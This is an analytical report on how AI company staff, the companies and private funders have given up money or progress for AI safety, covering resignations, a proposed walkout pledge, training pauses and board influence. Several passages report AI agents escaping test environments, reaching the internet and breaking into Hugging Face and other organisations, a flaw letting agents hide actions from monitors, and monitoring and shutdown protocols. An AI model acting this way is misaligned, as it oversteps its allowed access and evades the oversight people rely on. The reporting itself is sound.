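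In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that worried staff have more power than they use. American labour law protects "concerted activity", which means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions, even without a formal union. A company may not fire them for belonging to such a group or for planning demands together. Alexander suggests that fear of self-improving AI could count as a workplace issue because such AI would also take researchers' jobs. He adds that a few dozen leading researchers would be so hard to replace that they could strike over other safety issues without legal protection.

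Alexander also thinks staff could arrange a slowdown more easily than executives, because agreements between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a risky design before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff to refuse as well. He concedes that this may be at the edge of what the law allows. Companies can also hire replacements during a strike, and American labour law doesn't protect supervisors, which could exclude some of the most influential researchers.

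### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* compares the reasons they say the company gave them. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told she had opened an executive's email, which she said she did by accident and reported within minutes.

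OpenAI gave a different account in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Alexander thinks the leaking accusation now looks false, but OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

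The researchers lost their jobs, but they may not have knowingly risked them for safety. Not long before, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. If he meant it, he didn't think speaking out would put his job at risk.

His former colleagues may now think otherwise. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Suppose an employee with $2 million in unvested shares believes that speaking out would raise her chance of dismissal by five percentage points. Her expected loss from speaking out is then $100,000 in shares, even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is true.

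### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of those who refused. Kokotajlo refused to sign. The New York Times put his vested equity at about $1.7 million, and he said it was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

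Kokotajlo kept his vested equity in the end, so he gave up only his salary and the equity that had not yet vested. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the exit terms in Vox that May, and Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and it released former employees from the agreement.

His refusal is still among the strongest evidence that an employee was willing to give up money for safety, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. It also meant that anyone leaving OpenAI after May 2024 could criticize the company without putting vested shares at risk, so a later critic's words are weaker evidence of sacrifice than his were.

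### Jacob Coxon's shares

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The size of his grant isn't public. Suppose it was worth $8 million and vested evenly over four years, but with nothing vesting until he had worked six months. Two more months would have earned him an eighth of it, or $1 million, and he would have had to stay the full four years to collect the rest.

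He left about two months before the first vesting date and about ten weeks before the company's stock market listing. Most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires when the shares began trading, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). He seems not to have planned the timing, and told the New York Times that the decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". But leaving early made him more credible, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation.

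Coxon did stand to gain from OpenAI, where he had worked before joining Anthropic. He kept his OpenAI shares, although he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. When the political scientist Robert Reich asked him about this at Stanford in November, Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money" but said that he liked money, NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports. He said he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything.

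People mocked Coxon online, and a few days later he pledged the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The pledge is only stated willingness until he hands over the money, and embarrassment may explain it as well as a change of mind does. When he left Anthropic, Coxon gave up a grant that might have made him rich, but he still had OpenAI shares that could do the same, which made leaving easier. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected to lose most of what his family owned.

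### Other departures

Most people who left over safety gave up less, or an unknown amount. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, resigned after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings within about a week in February 2026.

Some people who leave one frontier company join another. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's value has risen so much since then that moving may have paid better than staying. His move also made OpenAI's staff slightly less worried on average, and Anthropic's slightly more.

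McCoy, who had signed the July letter without wanting to stop AI, had resigned from OpenAI by early December 2026. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा* reports that McCoy no longer thought the work there was helping to prevent permanent human powerlessness. McCoy considers extinction less likely than people living under machine rule, which is still a catastrophic risk as this report uses the term, because people would have permanently lost control. But McCoy also had a new project to go to, a campaign for humans and AI to develop together, and said the response to its first conference had encouraged the move.

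Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military contracts after spending a year organising colleagues against them. HR News reports that she thinks attention to "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. Her resignation shows that some AI staff will leave over a moral objection, but it isn't evidence about catastrophic risk. Counts of "AI researchers who quit over ethics" that include cases like hers overstate how many left because they feared extinction.

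### People missing from the record

The public record consists mostly of people who publicized their departures. It omits those who quietly moved from training models to safety work, and those who turned down a job at a frontier company because they thought the work was dangerous. A researcher who declined an Anthropic offer in 2024 may have given up more than Kokotajlo or Coxon, but nobody keeps a list of refused offers. People have therefore probably made more sacrifices than are publicly known. But tens of thousands of people work at these companies, and only a handful are known to have given up large sums.

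Departures can also lower the share of staff who are worried about catastrophe. If 40 people on a team of 100 are worried, ten of them resign, and only two of their ten replacements are worried, the share falls from 40 to 32 per cent. Readers of a later survey could conclude that arguments for caution had become less persuasive, although nobody had changed their mind.

Wealth makes departures harder to interpret too. Losing $2 million in unvested shares is a much bigger sacrifice for an employee with few savings than for one who already owns $40 million in vested shares. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If resignations rise after that, some of the people leaving will be more worried about AI, but others will be leaving because they can afford to stop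 working. What they do next would help to distinguish the two groups, since someone who leaves out of fear is more likely to take up safety work or campaigning than to retire.

### Whether staying does more good

Many worried employees say they can do more good by staying. Alexander defends a version of this view and opposes what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which includes urging worried employees to quit regardless of their role or what rival companies do. Mowshowitz summarises his case in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander argues that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that in most of the futures that go well, the companies build very powerful AI anyway and manage to make it safe. He thinks that is more likely if they still employ people who take the danger seriously.

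Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for a future without a pause, but he thinks public resignations clearly raise the alarm and that one person's departure may do little harm to a company's safety work. He also objects on moral grounds that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he does not accept "someone else would do it" as one.

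The work of the three researchers OpenAI fired shows what employees can achieve by staying at a company. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, whose investigation revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor what AI systems are thinking, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Neither could have done this work in the same way from outside, but they could do it only as long as OpenAI's managers allowed it.

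Coxon's resignation reached far more people than his work had. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and members of Congress called for investigations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two senior employees who were staying publicly confirmed some of what he said. Their confirmation made Coxon harder to dismiss because they had an interest in defending Anthropic. One of them, Samuel Marks, added that the most senior staff are the most concerned.

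Even so, Coxon said at Stanford that he might have had at least as much impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he might go back. Safety research would have meant changing jobs, because he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The case for staying is much stronger for someone who tests models for danger than for someone whose work makes them more capable.

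Whether a safety researcher does more good by resigning may also depend on how many colleagues have already left. Suppose, with invented figures, that her work removes 0.2 per cent of the risk of catastrophe and her replacement would do three quarters as well. Leaving would then give up a 0.05 per cent reduction in risk. If a public resignation raises the chance of a joint slowdown by 0.2 percentage points, and a slowdown would halve the risk, resigning removes 0.1 per cent of the risk, and she should leave. But if nine colleagues have already resigned and her resignation attracts a tenth of the attention, the benefit falls to 0.01 per cent, and she does more good by staying.

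Nobody knows the real numbers, so employees can easily choose the ones that favour the job they already have. Someone who stays to have influence could guard against motivated reasoning by writing down what she expects to change within a year and what would make her leave, then showing the list to a friend outside the company before her next shares vest. If none of the changes she expected has happened after a year and she finds a new reason to stay, the shares are a likely explanation.

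### A pledge to walk out together

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a pledge that would take effect only once at least N employees of every frontier company had signed it. Those who signed would then stop improving AI models for at least K months. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

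The organisers would first survey employees to find out which version, if any, they would accept. They would then collect pledges on a secure website, publish a running total for each company under a code name, and keep the signatories' names secret unless the pledge took effect. A worried employee could therefore sign without becoming the only person to walk out. The author was inspired by biologists who agreed to halt their work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules).

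The hardest technical problem is verifying that each signatory works at a frontier company, since outsiders could otherwise inflate the totals. The organisers could email work addresses, but an employer might notice, and a leak could expose everyone who had signed. The author had no real solution and doubted that any method of checking work email would be risk-free. Signatories would also need a way to withdraw, particularly if they changed jobs.

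Employees who walk out may lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China could lose their jobs and also draw the government's attention. Others may not have the savings to go several months without pay, or may doubt that a walkout would achieve anything.

Requiring signatures from every company would make the pledge hard to trigger. If each of seven companies independently had an 80 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven reaching it would be 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. With three companies it would be 51 per cent. The real chances are probably linked, since people are more likely to sign when they see the totals rising elsewhere. But the July letter asked for much less and still drew only 199 signatures from Google, by Trask's count, and hardly any from xAI. Leaving xAI out would also create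 a problem. One reader of the proposal estimated that the less careful companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need their staff to join too.

A low N would be easier to reach but might not slow development. Two hundred people, about 2 per cent of the staff Trask counted at OpenAI, could delay the next model if they ran its training, but probably not if they were scattered across the company. Signatories would risk little while the total was far below N, so early pledges would be only slightly better evidence than a letter. The evidence would get stronger as the total approached N and signatories had to decide whether to withdraw.

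The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who would. As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have launched the pledge, and no group of employees at a frontier company is known to have walked out over catastrophic risk. Campaign groups organised the "National Walkout" of 20 October as a protest for the general public and advertised it in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Alexander warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. Staff who walked out would then give up as much as before but delay the next model less.

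## What companies have given up

Executives can stop a training run without employees walking out. Some companies promised years ago to stop in certain circumstances or to set aside resources for safety, and enough time has passed to compare those promises with what they did.

### Three promises

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. The company worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave as a typical trigger the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

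OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions, so it has given up nothing under the promise. It decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and whether that rival is ahead, so it can keep the promise without ever acting on it. By September 2026, OpenAI's leaders were speaking openly about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, but they meant their own model. Altman's offer to slow down alongside rivals is a smaller commitment than the Charter's, because OpenAI would keep competing.

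In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The pledge did not include any computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that July and used 1,000 over the four years, keeping the promise would have taken 20 units, or 2 per cent of the total.

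OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, within days of both its leaders resigning. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to its share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups but did not say how much computing power the team had received.

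Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, promised that the company would unilaterally pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic had concluded that *s*, the share of the risk it would remove by stopping alone, could be negative.

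That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it also had less careful rivals. By 2026 its business was far larger, and a pause would have cost it much more. Giving up a promise when it becomes expensive looks like motivated reasoning. But the evidence had also changed. Rivals had caught up with or overtaken each other several times in those years, and a pause by one company had become less likely to slow the field.

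### What companies gave up in 2026

Companies also gave things up for safety in 2026 without a government order. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February until June. The model had found security flaws nearly two decades old in widely used software. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about the company, reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

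In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and at least one other company. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, though it soon restored a more limited form of code execution. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

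Smaller training runs and work on products continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the pause was the first time the company had halted any AI development over safety. OpenAI said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue that month at more than $40 billion, so even $15 million is about three hours of revenue. But the estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the delay to new models.

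The permanent safeguards may cost more than the pause did. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor its most capable models during training and testing. Staff are supposed to pause the work if these systems raise an alarm that they can't show to be false within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is separate from the 2023 pledge, also of 20 per cent, which was for research.

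Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are the practice settings in which a model learns, so pausing them can delay the next model. Halting the evaluations costs little revenue unless a release depends on the results, but it leaves the company knowing less about what its models can do.

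Altman announced on 12 September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that this was an "ill-advised moment" because of everything happening with safety. But Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Rules Out OpenAI IPO in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been considering a delay until 2027 since June. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that she also said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility. OpenAI therefore gave up little for safety by waiting, and perhaps nothing. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that his company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Outsiders would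 need to know the original release date, and whether the model was otherwise ready, to judge how much Meta gave up.

On 20 September another OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the company's network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. After fixing these, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, but it could keep selling access to the models it had already released.

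During the same pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI has since said it wanted more time to meet its own safety criteria. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use and for other companies' products, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore waited about two to seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on the October date OpenAI had planned.

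In the autumn, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

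Anthropic's revenue averaged a little under $5.8 billion a month in the third quarter. If the next model would have raised that by a fifth (an invented figure), releasing it six weeks late would postpone about $1.6 billion of sales. The cost may be lower, because smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If about 150 people move in all, that is roughly 3 per cent of its workforce, though presumably a larger share of the people who make its models more capable.

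### What triggered each step

| Step | What came just before it | How the company might benefit anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | The model turned out to be very good at finding security flaws | Criminals are less likely to use its product |
| OpenAI's August pause | Its agents attacked other companies, and a new model did worryingly well in hacking tests | Another attack is less likely |
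| Anthropic halts tests and training environments | Its models broke into three organisations | Another break-in is less likely |
| OpenAI postpones its share offering | Public alarm about AI | It avoids a listing at a bad moment |
| OpenAI's September pause | A model reached the internet | Another escape is less likely |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | It avoids selling a product that oversteps its instructions |
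| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident, according to Anthropic | Thieves find its next model harder to steal |

Five of these seven steps followed an incident or a worrying test result. People had been making general arguments about catastrophe for a decade without getting OpenAI to pause training. Those arguments may still have mattered, because they helped to produce the rules that applied when something went wrong. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to pause development if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached that level. The August pause therefore partly kept a promise that OpenAI had made before it knew what it would have to give up. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging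 Face* (2026), so its next dangerous model may fall under different rules.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much the July attack mattered. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", yet its announcement gave the attack as one of two reasons for acting. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If so, the attack affected him in a way that years of argument had not. The sceptical forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 had also expected demonstrations to move them more than theory.

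An incident changes a company's incentives as well as its leaders' beliefs. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of them that suffered damage might sue, and a court would probably be harder on a company that had let its agents escape twice. Members of Congress were also proposing new limits, including an AI Kill Switch Act described in an article on Rep. Lieu's website. An executive who cared only about lawsuits and regulation might therefore have ordered the same pauses as one who worried about catastrophe.

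The way the pauses ended suggests that the companies were mostly responding to particular faults. OpenAI resumed training in October once it had repaired its software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Executives convinced that their next model might kill everyone would presumably have wanted more than that before continuing.

Publicity is harder to test as a cause, because AI safety was in the news from July onwards. Most press coverage of the September escape came about a week after OpenAI had stopped training, so it can't have caused that pause, though OpenAI may have acted because it expected coverage. Staff pressure is just as hard to separate from other possible causes. More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter before OpenAI announced its August pause, but the attack on Hugging Face came before both the letter and the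 pause.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best candidate for restraint that came from argument. Tech Trenches points out that the company had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in its filing for the share sale, so it must have decided within about seven weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation. In those weeks its staff were pressing for caution and its chief executive was publicly calling for a slower pace. But the company gave protection against theft as its reason in the filing, and a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would also want to protect its most valuable product. The reassignment of engineers to alignment work is better evidence of concern about safety, because that work does less to protect the company's property.

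### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei (2026) set out his case for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon announced his resignation. He wrote that he had been convinced by AI systems' growing role in building their successors, which was speeding up progress, and by the Hugging Face attack, which had shown how agents could go beyond their task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents could take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk.

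His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the evaluators have since begun work. Anthropic gives up some secrecy and may be embarrassed if the evaluators find problems, but the commitment doesn't oblige it to slow down.

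Amodei made the slowdown conditional on agreement from others. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where antitrust law is an obstacle. The United States and its allies would then seek agreements with authoritarian countries, including China. The easiest of these would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei considered a full pause the most difficult.

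Altman replied that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little to address fears about dangerous models inside companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered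 the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg suggested that companies did not need to slow down together, and gave Meta's delayed model as an example of a company acting alone.

None of these replies set a date or a number of participants, so none was yet a conditional commitment that could change a rival's decision. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on a common ceiling for their models' capabilities until they can monitor the models better. A company can't tell whether others have kept to a limit unless everyone measures progress in the same way. One possible measure is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the prediction error fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks new abilities could appear at around 0.7.

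A limit based on this measure would be easy to evade. Companies test their models on different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and a company can make a model much more capable after pretraining without changing its score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures with common standards for testing and openness. He did not announce an agreement or a limit that OpenAI would follow on its own.

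Anthropic's proposals of 30 November give a rough idea of how much more restraint it would accept if its rivals were bound too. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait alone. The comparison can't show how the company would behave if the law passed, but it fits the racing models, in which restraint puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals share it.

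Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what test result or level of risk would convince it. On the same day as Amodei's proposals, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They also wanted common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster rivals, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. By OpenAI's own account, its September pause had put it at that disadvantage.

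### Publicity and self-interest

Tech Trenches interprets all this as marketing. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date, and the company does not have to disclose the new one. It also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose about 7 per cent on the day it publicised the delay, although index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless of the news.

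The same blog post's author nevertheless believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a company that makes a false statement in a share prospectus risks legal penalties. Anthropic also made the disclosure before the sale, when it could have put investors off. The releases show only that Anthropic kept selling models it had already trained, and delaying the next one will mostly affect its revenue in 2027.

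Another suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would set both the standards and the limit on the pace of progress, with permission to ignore antitrust law. Gomez has a commercial interest in avoiding rules written by his rivals. A limit on the pace of progress would help the leaders keep their position if it made catching up harder. But it could also help their competitors catch up, because a cap on capability would hold back the leaders first.

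Lobbying gives some idea of what the companies want from regulation. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states while publicly calling for safety measures. Amodei, by contrast, presents his proposals for federal law as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on state AI laws, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz. A company that wanted a weak federal law to shield it from stricter state laws would probably not take that position. Mowshowitz does not doubt that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices, but he considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate" for the AI it is trying to build.

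Outside evaluators could settle some of these arguments if companies let them publish what they find. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned that a company controls any voluntary arrangement, at least until it makes the terms firm and public. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses in practice, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

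By early December 2026, OpenAI's training pauses had ended and Anthropic's pretraining delay had at least a month left. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. The public will no longer have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the delay if the embedded evaluators can report when pretraining starts and which standards the company had met by then.

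## What private funders have tried

Private donors funded work on catastrophic risk before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who later helped found those companies, took part in the first large effort. Donors have since paid for a seat on OpenAI's board, an early stake in Anthropic, and training for newcomers to AI safety. Most of their spending is public, but nobody can observe what developers would have done without the money.

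### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young non-profit run by volunteers, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. FLI wanted to make safety a respectable subject among researchers and then pay some of them to work on it. Its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists among the results an open letter with more than 8,600 signatures, a document on research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk.

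The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* claims that few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. This is weak evidence that the conference persuaded them, because FLI chose whom to invite and the letter asked only for research to make AI more robust and beneficial. Someone who thought extinction absurd could sign it without giving anything up. Staff of Google DeepMind and Facebook did sign, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Comparing surveys from before and after the conference can't show what it changed either. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about 170 AI experts in 2012 and 2013 how likely advanced AI was to end in catastrophe, but Katja Grace's first survey, in 2016, drew on a different group of researchers. Some opinions were probably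 changing anyway, since Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had drawn attention to the subject in 2014.

Elon Musk, the donor, changed his conduct most visibly. He said he gave the money because leading researchers agreed that AI safety matters: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015).

FLI used the money to run the first grant competition for academic work on AI safety. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 won an average of about $190,000 each. FLI had planned to spend $6 million of Musk's donation. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than that could fund. It thought the competition would have been very unlikely to fund the additional projects otherwise, but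 that some would probably have found funding elsewhere.

The competition was less successful at reaching people who worked on the most advanced systems. FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants wondered whether a grant that small was worth the paperwork. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, and few of the winning projects concerned deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. Small grants were most attractive to people who already wanted to do the work. Winners such as Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano already took the risk seriously, so the money mostly let worried researchers do more work on it.

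Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Some people who fear AI believe early warnings inspired new AI companies more than they restrained existing ones. The conference was not much to blame for OpenAI, since Musk had been publicly warning about AI since 2014.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI from inside. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the foundation's grant of $30 million over three years, which came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and only a little from the work its money paid for.

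The OpenAI board seat was expensive by the standards of the field. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for years, an eighth as much as it gave OpenAI, over the same length of time (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that OpenAI mainly gained approval from a funder known for its concern about safety. That approval may have helped OpenAI recruit researchers worried about AI risk, who could make it more careful but also speed up its work.

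Karnofsky's vote initially counted for a lot, since he was one of only four remaining directors OpenAI listed when Musk left the board in early 2018. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days, partly because staff threatened to leave. Toner lost her seat, which left nobody on the board who had worked for Open Philanthropy.

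Toner testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company had routinely left its directors uninformed and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Musk's lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). If her account is right, the directors could not have delayed ChatGPT, because they didn't know it was coming.

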